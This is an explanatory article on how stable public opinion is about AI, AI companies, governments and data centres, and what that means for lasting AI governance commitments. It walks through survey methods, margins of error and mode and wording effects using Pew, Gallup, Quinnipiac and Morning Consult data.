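# How stable views of AI developers and governments are, and whether agreement on AI governance can last

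## What makes opinion stable or changeable

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) takes in the technology itself, the companies that build it, and the governments that regulate it or compete over it. These opinions do not move together. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Over those three years the share of people with a favourable opinion of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, a median across 20 countries given by Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*

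The contrast matters for AI governance because legislators, diplomats and executives consider public opinion when they make rules and promises, and may drop them when it changes. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about when and why opinion changes. Most of their evidence comes from American surveys about subjects such as taxes, welfare and war, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

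### One person's answers and the public's total

Aggregate opinion is the share of a whole population that holds a view, whoever the holders are. Individual stability is the extent to which the same person gives the same answer when a pollster asks again later. Simple arithmetic links them. If a fraction *a* of the population comes round to a view between two surveys, and a fraction *b* gives it up, then:

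new share = old share + *a* − *b*

When the share of people who hold a view stays the same, we can infer very little about how many changed their minds. If 52% of people are worried about something, and 15% of the population stops worrying while another 15% starts, the total is still 52% even though 30% of the population has switched. A change in the total only gives us a minimum. If the share of people who hold a view falls by 22 points in one country, at least 22% of the people there must have abandoned it, setting aside births, deaths and migration.

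Americans' overall level of concern about AI stayed flat while younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Some people moved from one age bracket to the next, but that alone would hardly explain changes this large.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published the classic evidence that individuals' opinions are unstable. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice running, when tossing a coin would have produced ten. Party loyalty was much steadier than any policy view. A person's first answer also predicted the third about as well as the second answer did. If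 people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answer should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that on any given issue a hard core of people had fixed opinions, and the rest had no real opinion and answered more or less at random.

Other researchers attributed unstable answers to vague questions. A person with a settled view may choose "agree" one year and "disagree" the next if the wording is vague, and averaging several questions on the same subject does make people look more consistent. Freeder, Lenz and Turney tested this explanation in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, using a survey in which the same Americans were asked in 1972 and 1976 to place themselves and the presidential candidates on four economic issues. Among people who placed the candidates correctly relative to each other on all four issues, the correlation between their own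 averaged positions in the two years was 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Among people who got all four wrong, it was 0.36. Both groups answered the same questions, so vague wording cannot easily explain the gap. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, mainly those who know where the parties stand and agree with their own party. They leave open whether people learn the parties' positions before or after forming stable views.

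Public opinion as a whole usually changes little, and slowly. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, the public's answers never shifted by as much as 6 percentage points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error. Of the 556 significant changes, 44% were smaller than 10 points. Only 13% were as large as 20 or 30 points, and these usually followed many years of gradual movement. Rapid reversals were also uncommon. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to detect them, 31 showed opinion moving one way and then back within a few years.

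Page and Shapiro think people answering at random could not produce such steady totals, because random answers would tend to split evenly, while real ones often produce lopsided majorities that differ from question to question in ways that make sense. That seems right, but it shows only that *some* respondents have real opinions, which Converse never denied. Page and Shapiro also exempt the popularity of presidents and candidates from their claim of stability. Favourable opinion of a foreign country is probably closer to a president's popularity than to a view on a policy such as pensions, so a fall of 22 points in three years does not contradict their claim.

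Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, try to explain how both bodies of research can be right. Part of their answer is that when people misread a question or answer it by mistake, the errors cancel out across many people but not in one person's answers. They also point out that pollsters and experimenters study different issues. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues while those issues are in the news, when people have had time to form firm opinions. Experimenters want to see opinions change, so they pick obscure issues, such as the regulation of hog farms. And outside the laboratory, people usually hear arguments from both sides, which push different people in opposite directions.

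An earlier experiment by Druckman and Dennis Chong illustrates the last of these. In December 2009, about 1,300 Americans rated their support for the Patriot Act, the law that widened US surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated it again about ten days later. Before the ratings, different groups read arguments about stopping terrorists, arguments about civil liberties, both or neither. The researchers also used standard psychological techniques to lead some people to form firm opinions at the outset and others to form weak ones. People with weak opinions adopted whichever position they had read about last, and drifted back when they read nothing further. People with firm opinions kept their original position and rated the opposing argument lower than did people who read that argument first. Yet the average rating across everyone in the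 weak group barely changed, from 4.40 the first time to 4.38 the second.

This cancelling depended on the researchers giving each argument to similar numbers of people. Druckman and Leeper note that the *New York Times* also gave the two arguments nearly equal space between 2001 and 2005. Not every issue gets such balanced coverage. When most people have weak opinions and news coverage heavily favors one side, overall opinion should shift toward that side, and it should shift back if the coverage does.

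### What moves the total

The most successful account of movement compares the public to a person adjusting a thermostat. Christopher Wlezien, who proposed it in 1995, assumed that people have some preferred level of policy and call for more or less depending on where policy stands now:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level people want, P is the level they have, and R is their demand for more. If the government does more and P* stays the same, R falls. In this thermostatic response, opinion moves against the direction of current policy. Support for "more regulation of AI" could therefore drop after a government regulates AI, even if people want the same amount of regulation as before, because some of them now have it.

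Most people do not follow policy closely enough to know P, which is a problem for this account. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, suggests that they don't need to follow it closely. Americans mostly know which party holds the White House and that Democrats tend to expand government while Republicans tend to shrink it, and they infer from this which way policy is moving. Barack Obama's health care law relied on private insurers and on a requirement to buy insurance, an idea that came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The public still took it for a liberal measure because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats passed it.

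The inference works only where the parties regularly take opposite sides, so Atkinson and colleagues divide issues by whether they do. On partisan issues, which make up most of the series they analysed, opinion swings around a long-run average as the presidency changes hands. On issues where the parties broadly agree, such as the space programme, opinion may stay steady or drift, but its movements don't track which party holds the White House. On a few other issues, namely racial equality, women's equality and gay rights, opinion has moved in one direction for decades, as people changed their minds and younger generations replaced older ones.

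On this view, a new issue usually starts without clear party positions, so people cannot use the president's party to guess where policy is heading, and the thermostatic swings should not occur. If the parties later take opposite sides, the swings should begin. The theory cannot identify a lasting drift early on, because for the first five years or so, a shift that will continue for fifty years looks much like half of a swing.

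John Zaller's account of public opinion gives political leaders the main role. In a 1992 book, he argued that people *receive* political messages if they pay attention, *accept* those from sources they trust, and answer pollsters by *sampling* whatever is on their minds. A signal from a politician or other leader that tells followers what position to take is called an elite cue. Zaller (2012) revisited the theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, drawing partly on a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who did not want higher taxes. The two positions have no logical connection, but the parties had combined them, and the people who followed politics most closely had adopted the combination. As Zaller says, though, a single survey cannot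 prove this explanation.

When an issue is new, people's answers to survey questions about it should vary widely and change easily with the wording. If party leaders then disagree about it in public, a partisan gap should open between their supporters, and it should be widest among people who follow politics. If the leaders agree, their supporters' views should move in the same direction.

Zaller's second thoughts weaken his theory. He thinks the evidence that leaders can shape opinion has never been stronger, but he cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that partisans who adopt their leader's position give it little weight when they vote. He also thinks he neglected opinions that polls miss and politicians fear. In 1963, President Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief, though polls at the time showed no such depth of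 feeling. Leaders who act on guesses about what the public will want are partly following the public, so agreement between leaders and followers does not show who moved first.

Statements by people other than politicians also count. Page and Shapiro found that television reports of what experts and commentators said went along with especially large changes in opinion. What these people say ought to matter more on a technical subject, where the public has less experience of its own to weigh against it.

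How much people care about an issue is separate from which side they take. Salience is the attention an issue gets and how much it counts in people's decisions. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic "crises" follows a cycle that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. Specialists worry about the problem before the public has heard of it. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, begins to see what a solution would cost, and loses interest. The issue passes into what Matthew Cahn, summarising the model, calls "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals. For a new issue, Downs would predict a surge of interest followed by boredom, even if the problem remains unsolved.

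Critics have objected that attention can last longer when governments create new institutions to deal with a problem. The timing makes this plausible. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the model, reports that organisational activity peaks when public concern is at its height or just afterwards. An agency created then may still be at work after most people have lost interest.

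More than one of these accounts may hold for the same issue, but they produce different patterns in the data. If opinion is thermostatic, support for regulation should fall among both Democrats and Republicans once the government has regulated. If people follow elite cues, the two parties' supporters should move apart when their leaders split. If attention fades, fewer people should name the issue as important, but the share who favour a given rule may not change at all. Slow cultural change should appear as a gap between generations that persists as the younger people grow older. Most news reports give only a single national percentage, which cannot distinguish between these accounts.

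### Whether policy follows opinion

Shifts in public opinion matter for the rules on AI only to the extent that governments respond to them. The standard evidence that governments do respond is *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983), which compared changes in American opinion and policy between 1935 and 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. According to *Page and Shapiro* on Wikisum, an archive of notes by graduate students, policy followed a shift in opinion "more often than not". Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they cautioned against inferring that American government as a whole responds democratically.

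The main doubt is that a president who wants a policy may first campaign for it, change public opinion, and then enact it. Opinion would change before policy, as it does in the data, but the president would have caused both changes. As Wikisum points out, checking whether opinion shifts after a law takes effect does not rule this out, and Page and Shapiro themselves later argued that presidents can change opinion. The thermostatic pattern in opinion partly answers this doubt. If governments simply talked the public into their policies, demand for more should rise as policy expands, but on many issues it falls. However, this evidence covers opinion only after policy has changed, so it does not rule out an earlier campaign that moved the public.

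Salience also limits the effect. Politicians have the most reason to follow public opinion when they expect voters to notice and remember what they do. On issues that few voters follow, interest groups and officials have more room to get their way, especially after a law has passed and someone has to work out the details. A large majority in a poll on AI rules may therefore influence policy less than a smaller majority on an issue that decides votes.

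All this bears on how long governance commitments last. A governance commitment is a law, order, treaty, declaration or company pledge that binds or promises future conduct on AI. It is durable if it is still in force, and still carried out, years after it was made. Both conditions are needed because a government can leave a law in force but stop enforcing it, and a company can keep a pledge on its website long after its engineers have stopped following it.

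## How opinion is tracked over time, and how false shifts arise

To find out whether opinion has changed, a pollster has to ask the same question at least twice. If the answers differ, people may have changed their minds, or the pollster may have happened to reach different people, switched from telephone to web, or asked a month after a war broke out.

### Fresh samples and returning respondents

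In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question each time. This works well for tracking aggregate opinion because each sample represents the current population, including people who have just turned 18. It cannot show how many people changed their minds, or which ones, but a panel survey can because researchers interview the same people each time.

Suppose a pollster asks 600 people whether they trust AI developers, and asks the same 600 again a year later:

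| | Trust in year 2 | Do not trust in year 2 | Total in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in year 1** | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| **Do not trust in year 1** | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| **Total in year 2** | 300 | 300 | 600 |

In each year, half of the 600 respondents trust the developers, but 200 people, a third of the sample, have switched sides between the two years. Two cross-sectional surveys would give the pollster only the totals, which are the same in both years.

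Real answers show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Some Americans' views of China turned more negative after 2020* compared the answers 1,897 people gave in March 2020 and March 2022. Among the public as a whole, the share with an unfavourable view of China rose from 79% to 82%. Over the same two years, 26% of people became more negative and 17% more positive. Much of this movement was between "somewhat" and "very" unfavourable, but about 10% went from favourable to unfavourable, and about 5% went the other way.

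Some of that switching is probably noise. Imagine that nobody's real view changes, but that each person gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *e* every time. The share who appear to switch is then:

2*e*(1 − *e*)

With *e* = 0.21, this comes to a third, so the table above could describe 600 people with completely settled views who each answer wrongly about one time in five. Two interviews cannot distinguish error from change. Converse's third interview helped because people who really changed their minds should keep their new answer, while people who answered wrongly should return to their old one. Kiley's *Nobody (really) changes*, a post, describes research with Steve Vaisey on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. It concludes that lasting change in any kind of attitude is "extremely rare" among American adults. Views of a new technology may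 well be less settled.

Pew's American figures come from its American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults it now recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses. Pew mostly uses the panel for cross-sections, drawing a new sample from it for each survey and publishing the totals. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 12% responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those Pew then invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the members sampled that month took part. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%.

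Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party, voting in 2024 and other characteristics. Weighting may not correct for other traits that make people willing to join a panel. If panel members are unusually relaxed about technology, for example, Pew's figure for concern about AI would be too low. But if that bias is the same every year, the change from one year to the next would still be about right.

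Another weakness of panels is that answering repeated surveys may change what people think or how they answer, an effect known as panel conditioning. Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, describe how Pew tested for it. In November 2019 the whole panel answered questions about following the news. Pew then left 1,000 of them out of its later surveys on the subject and invited the other 10,855 to six more. In August 2020 both groups answered some of the original questions again.

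In the heavily surveyed group, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, against 57% of the others. If surveys made people more interested in public affairs, their figure should have been higher. Amaya and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that people stop exaggerating once they trust the pollster. This makes answers more accurate, but if a panel's members became more practised over time, attention to politics could appear to fall by several points even if actual attention had not changed. Pew recruits new members about once a year, which should limit the problem. The experiment did not cover AI, and people who answer questions about AI every year might start reading more about it.

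### How big a change has to be

In June 2025, 50% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2025) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In June 2026, the share was 52% (Pew Research Center, 2026). This two-point difference may or may not reflect a real rise in concern.

Chance can easily put the result from a sample of a few thousand people a percentage point or two away from the figure for the whole population. In about 95 samples out of 100, the result should differ from that figure by no more than the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) gives a margin of 1.6 points for the 5,023 people who answered in 2025. The margin was 1.8 points for the 3,488 who answered in 2026.

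The margin for the *difference* is larger than either of these, since both surveys can be wrong. It is smaller than their sum, since both are unlikely to be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions. If the samples are independent, the squares add up:

√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.8 ≈ 2.4 points

A rise of 2 points is within the 2.4-point margin, so these two surveys do not show that concern rose. They do not show that it stayed flat either, because a rise of 4 points would also fit. The calculation is approximate. Pew rounds to whole percentages, so the measured change could be anywhere between 1 and 3 points, and some panel members probably answered in both years, which would make the true margin slightly smaller. Even so, a headline saying that concern rose would be poorly supported. The jump from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and summer 2023, by contrast, was far too large for sampling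 error to explain.

The margin of error depends on weighting as well as sample size. The March 2022 survey reported in *Seven-in-Ten Americans Now See Russia as an Enemy* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2022) had 3,581 respondents, slightly more than the June 2026 survey, but its margin was 2.3 points. Weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others', and the more unequal the weights, the less precise the result. The pollster's published margin is therefore better than one calculated from the number of respondents.

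Changes in a partisan gap are harder to detect because they involve four uncertain numbers. Pew's margins of error were 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats in 2025, and 2.8 and 2.6 in 2026. Combined in the same way, they come to 5.0 points, so the gap would have to change by more than that in a year for anyone to be confident that it had changed. For adults under 30, the margin was 4.2 points in 2025. Even if it was 5 points in both 2023 and 2026, the 13-point rise in their concern between those years would easily exceed the 7 points needed.

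Some false shifts will still exceed the margin. If a pollster repeats 40 questions on which opinion has not changed, about two will seem to show a real change, and those two are the most likely to make the news.

### Daily trackers and unfamiliar companies

Morning Consult, an American polling company, asks about thousands of brands every day in more than 40 countries. Respondents say whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or choose "don't know / no opinion" (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Net trust is the share who trust the brand minus the share who don't. The company conducts 700 to 5,000 interviews about each brand per month in each country and publishes monthly or quarterly averages.

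The great advantage of a daily tracker is timing. If trust in a company collapses in March, a survey that runs every June cannot show whether the fall came before or after a scandal in April. Small movements from month to month are much less informative. For net trust, where *t* is the share who trust a brand, *d* the share who distrust it and *n* the number of interviews, the margin of error in a simple random sample is:

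1.96 × √[(*t* + *d* − (*t* − *d*)²) / *n*]

In March and April 2026, 17% of Americans trusted Anthropic and 9% distrusted it. At those levels, a change in its net trust between two months would need to exceed about 2 points to be distinguishable from zero with 5,000 interviews a month, or about 5 points with 700. Laughlin reports that Anthropic gained 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026, and that OpenAI lost 2.2. By the same calculation for each company, neither change is distinguishable from zero, even with 5,000 interviews in both months. The 6-point gain for Google's Gemini would be distinguishable from zero with 5,000 interviews but not with 700. Laughlin gives no margins of error and does not describe how Morning Consult recruits or weights its respondents.

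The other 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, so the company's rating could change considerably without anyone changing their mind. If another 20% of the public formed an opinion, with 8% trusting the company and 12% distrusting it, its net trust would fall from +8 to +4 even if everyone who already had an opinion kept it.

Some people may also make up an opinion on the spot, as Converse suspected they did about policy. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) tested something close to this in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* In March 2026, the Caltech researchers asked 2,187 registered voters which technology companies on a list they had heard of. One, Moros, did not exist. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of it, compared with 74% for OpenAI, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI.

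Few people, then, claim to know a company they don't when they can leave a box unticked. We don't know from this what they would do if a pollster asked how much they trusted Moros and offered only degrees of trust. Alvarez and colleagues measured awareness, and a person can recognise Anthropic's name without having any view of the company. Trackers are therefore safer if they offer a "no opinion" answer every time.

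### Why officials are harder to track

Officials are few and busy, and most ignore surveys. Suppose 100 members of a 400-seat legislature answer one. Even if the 100 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 8.5 points, and a change between two such surveys would have to exceed 12 points to be detectable. The sample is unlikely to be random, since legislators who care about AI have more reason to respond. If AI becomes a prominent issue and less interested members start replying too, average opinion among respondents could change while the legislature's stays the same.

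Turnover in office can also change the level of support among officials. If a quarter of the members leave, and 40% of the leavers but 60% of their replacements support an AI law, support rises by 5 percentage points even if no sitting member has changed position. That shift is real for predicting a vote, but misleading for judging whether officials can be persuaded. A panel that surveys the same officials repeatedly could separate turnover from changes of mind, but it would lose some of its members at each election.

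Surveys of officials also seldom repeat questions, so there may be no earlier figure for comparison. Votes, bills and speeches provide a longer record, but they show what politicians were willing to do in public, which may differ from what they think.

### Telephone and online answers

A change in survey method can look like a change in opinion. In March 2020 Pew asked Americans about China both by telephone and online. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports that 27% of telephone respondents had a favourable view, compared with 19% of online respondents. The telephone figure for 2019 was 26%, so continuing that series with the online figure for 2020 would show a fall of 7 points, when the telephone figure actually rose by 1.

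This is a mode effect. Pew Research Center's *What different survey modes and question types can tell us about Americans' views of China* suggests two reasons for it. On the telephone, 7% of people said they didn't know, an answer the online form did not offer. People may also be more willing to express a harsh opinion online than to a live interviewer.

Pew Research Center's *Examining how survey mode affects Americans' views of international affairs* found significant differences between the two methods on 57 of the 78 questions it compared, not only on those about China. On 19 the difference was 10 points or more. Far fewer online respondents skipped the question about NATO, so larger shares of them gave positive and negative opinions. The differences were larger for foreign leaders and organisations than for the United States and its president. Pew thinks this may be because people have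 thought less about distant subjects. If so, opinions of AI developers should be especially sensitive to a change of method.

Comparing only surveys that used the same method avoids this problem. In telephone surveys, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 47% in 2018 to 73% in summer 2020. In online surveys, the share who rated their feelings towards China below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 46% in 2018 to 67% in 2021. Opinion clearly got worse, since it did so under both methods.

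Pew's AI question has a much smaller problem of this kind. The panel answered entirely online until mid-2024, and Pew has since interviewed some members by telephone, including 126 of the 3,488 respondents in June 2026. Even if their answers differed from online answers by 13 points, as the unfavourable ratings of China did, the overall result would move by only about half a point.

### Wording, order and the news

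Small changes in a question can also make opinion appear to shift. In 2021 Pew asked half of its sample to rate China on a 0-to-100 scale and gave the other half the usual four answers, from very favourable to very unfavourable. On the scale, 67% were negative about China, compared with 76% of those given the four answers. About a fifth of those who got the scale chose exactly 50, a neutral position that the four answers did not allow. A pollster who replaced one version with the other would have reported a 9-point change even if no one's views had changed. Pew's AI series has a small break of this sort, because the November 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and later ones to "artificial intelligence".

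The meaning of a survey question can change even when its wording stays the same. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether they see China, on balance, as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. Its *Topline questionnaire* (2022) shows that the share choosing "enemy" fell from 35% in January 2022 to 25% in March. That drop is too large to be explained by sampling error. Yet Americans had not warmed to China. Pew's *China's Partnership With Russia Seen as Serious Problem for the U.S.* reports that unfavourable views had risen to 82%, from 76% a year earlier.

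Russia invaded Ukraine between the two surveys. Wike and colleagues found that the share of Americans calling Russia an enemy rose from 41% to 70% over those two months. Laura Silver, a Pew researcher, said in the Associated Press's *Survey: Americans increasingly see China as a threat* (2022) that the war had probably changed how people defined an enemy. She said in the South China Morning Post's *Americans say China's relationship with Russia is serious concern, survey finds* that people might now think the word implied something like an active invasion. Compared with Russia, China looked more like a competitor.

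This is an interpretation, since Pew did not ask people what they meant by "enemy". But the share fell by 10 points among both Republicans and Democrats, as one would expect if the word's meaning had changed for everyone.

Question order may have contributed, because earlier questions can bring a subject to mind and affect later answers. If the March questionnaire is numbered in the order people saw it, they answered questions about China's partnership with Russia and about Russia as a threat before the "enemy" question. Pew could have tested this by giving a random half of the sample the "enemy" question first.

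By March 2023 the share calling China an enemy had risen to 38%. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Are Critical of China's Global Role*, described this as a rise of 13 points in a year, and Time repeated the figure in a story about growing hostility. But the share was only 3 points higher than in January 2022, before the invasion. If both surveys had margins of error of 2.3 points, a change would need to exceed 3.3 points to be detectable, so the evidence that opinion generally hardened over those 14 months is weak. Over the same period, the share rose from 52% to 53% among Republicans and from 22% to 27% among Democrats.

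### How little long-running data there is

The best protection against being misled by one odd survey is a long series of identical questions, but few such series exist for AI. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States, and of only limited efforts elsewhere. Trackers in Germany and Britain came closest. The team's database held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023, but the wording varied too much between studies to form a trend. One study might ask about automation over the next five years and another about automation in the respondent's lifetime.

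Some questions, however, have been repeated over several years. Dreksler and colleagues cite one on which 73% of American adults said in January 2023 that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, a share largely unchanged since April 2015. Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021. But a single question covers only one part of what people think about AI. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed how Americans' views on trust, benefits and regulation are related, but used only one Pew survey, from 2024, because earlier ones rarely included comparable sets of questions.

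The gap is worse for China, where as of 2022 Pew had been unable to survey the public for several years because Beijing had tightened its rules on foreign organisations. Pew therefore has a long record of Americans' opinion of China, but not of Chinese opinion of the United States.

### Checking a headline

A main finding of Laughlin's report is that trust in AI is declining even as usage rises. Checking a claim like this starts with the exact question and answer options. Morning Consult asked Americans how much they trusted AI, and the share who answered "not at all" rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. The report also says that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but that figure includes the 27% who trust it "a little".

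The next step is to compare the change with its margin of error. The May survey had 1,048 respondents. If the August survey was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 4 points, well below the 9-point rise.

Whether trust appears to have risen or fallen can also depend on where the comparison starts. The claim of declining trust is based on another measure, the average net trust in ten AI brands. It was 6.2 in January 2025, peaked at 12.1 that October and was down to 8.5 in April 2026. Trust had fallen since October but was still higher than at the start of 2025.

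It also helps to check that the pollster used the same method and kind of sample each time, and whether anyone else found the same result. Pew's measure of concern about AI barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026, though concern is not the same as distrust. Outright distrust of AI probably grew after August 2025, but the brand figures do not show a long decline in trust.

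## American opinion of AI and of data centres, 2021 to 2026

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The national result changed substantially only once, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Opinion of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, changed much faster. A large majority of voters favoured building them, but little more than a year later a majority were opposed.

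### One jump in concern

| Share of US adults (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More excited than concerned** | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| **More concerned than excited** | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Concerned, ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Concerned, ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Concerned, ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
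| Concerned, ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Pew's December 2022 survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports the next survey, which 11,201 adults answered between July 31 and August 6, 2023. The share more concerned than excited had risen by 14 points. The share more excited than concerned had fallen by 5 points and the share who felt both equally by 10, so that second drop accounts for most of the net rise in concern.

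By then, a third of adults had heard a lot about AI, up 7 points since December. This wider awareness cannot by itself explain the rise in concern, because concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were the less worried group in both surveys. ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed are the obvious possible causes, but two surveys eight months apart cannot separate their effects.

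The total has hardly moved since, and the rise from 50% to 52% in the last year is within the margin of error. But among adults under 30, concern rose by 8 points in each of the last two years, and the share who were mainly excited has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. People moving in and out of the age group can't explain a change this fast, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

Fear for jobs is a likely reason for the rise in concern among under-30s. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 61% to 73%. Among people aged 50 to 64, whose concern about AI fell over the same period, the share rose only from 69% to 72%. This does not prove that fear for jobs caused the concern, since people who become more concerned about AI for another reason may also start to expect job losses.

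### Why other polls tell a different story

Taken alone, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) suggests that opinion of AI improved for two years and then worsened. In the annual survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

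Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a steeper decline in opinion of AI. In April 2025, 44% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 55% did. The share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

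An NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between February 27 and March 3, found that 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. AI's net rating was slightly lower than that of Immigration and Customs Enforcement and slightly higher than that of the Democratic Party. NBC published no earlier results for this question, so the poll does not show whether opinion was changing.

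Much of the difference in level comes from the answers on offer:

| Pollster and date | Choice | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% (equally) | 9% |
| Gallup, 2026 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% (equal amounts) | 9% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Negative or positive feelings | 46% | 27% (neutral) | 26% |
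| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | More harm or more good, in daily life | 55% | none | 34% |

NBC's poll also asked the same voters whether AI's risks outweighed its benefits, this time without offering a neutral answer. According to The Washington Times (2026), 57% said they did and 34% said the opposite. Among people who took a side, 64% were negative on the first question and 63% on the second. Removing the neutral answer therefore seems to have raised both shares but barely changed the ratio between them. Whether a poll finds that "most" Americans are against AI may depend on whether it offers a neutral answer.

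The answer choices in a poll also affect how quickly its results change. If bad news moves ten people in a sample of 100 from slightly favourable to slightly unfavourable views of AI, a poll that makes everyone choose a side will show the negative share rising by ten points. A poll that lets people answer that AI does "equal amounts" of good and harm may show no change, because all ten may give that answer both before and after the news. This could be why Quinnipiac's figure rose so sharply while Pew's barely moved.

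The lack of a middle answer cannot explain the 8-point rise in Gallup's figure, because Gallup offers one. The difference from Pew's result is probably due to the questions, since Pew asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks about its effects. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it does as much good as harm. In 2025, 50% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited and 31% told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, so at least 19% must have been concerned without thinking AI did more harm than good. If some of them came to think it did over the next year, Gallup's figure would rise and Pew's would stay the same.

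The same limit applies to anyone who was a little worried in 2023 and is now alarmed, since both count as "more concerned". A question about degrees of worry can detect that change. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of the 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Over almost the same period, Pew's "more concerned" share fell from 52% to 50%.

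The series conflict less than they appear to. Gallup's figures for 2023 and 2026 are within a point of each other, as are Pew's. The series are also consistent on young people. The share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, when the national figure was at its lowest, and then to 47% in 2026. Opinion of AI in general probably worsened between 2025 and 2026, mostly because young people changed sides and people who already had doubts became more negative.

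### The turn against data centres

The reversal on data centres is too large for differences in question wording to explain. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) compares three online surveys of registered voters, including one of 1,520 people in December 2025 and one of 2,702 in April 2026.

| Support / oppose building data centres (%) | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
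|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65 / 14 | 45 / 42 | 36 / 53 |
| In the local area | 51 / 26 | 36 / 52 | 25–26 / 65 |
| On property near home | 37 / 40 | 23 / 64 | 17–18 / 73–74 |

In March 2025 about a fifth of voters neither supported nor opposed building data centres nationally, and most had heard little or nothing about data centres in their own communities. Some of the later opposition therefore came from people who had started with no view. But support fell by 29 points in 13 months, so at least 29% of voters must have given up a favourable answer, even if they had not held it strongly.

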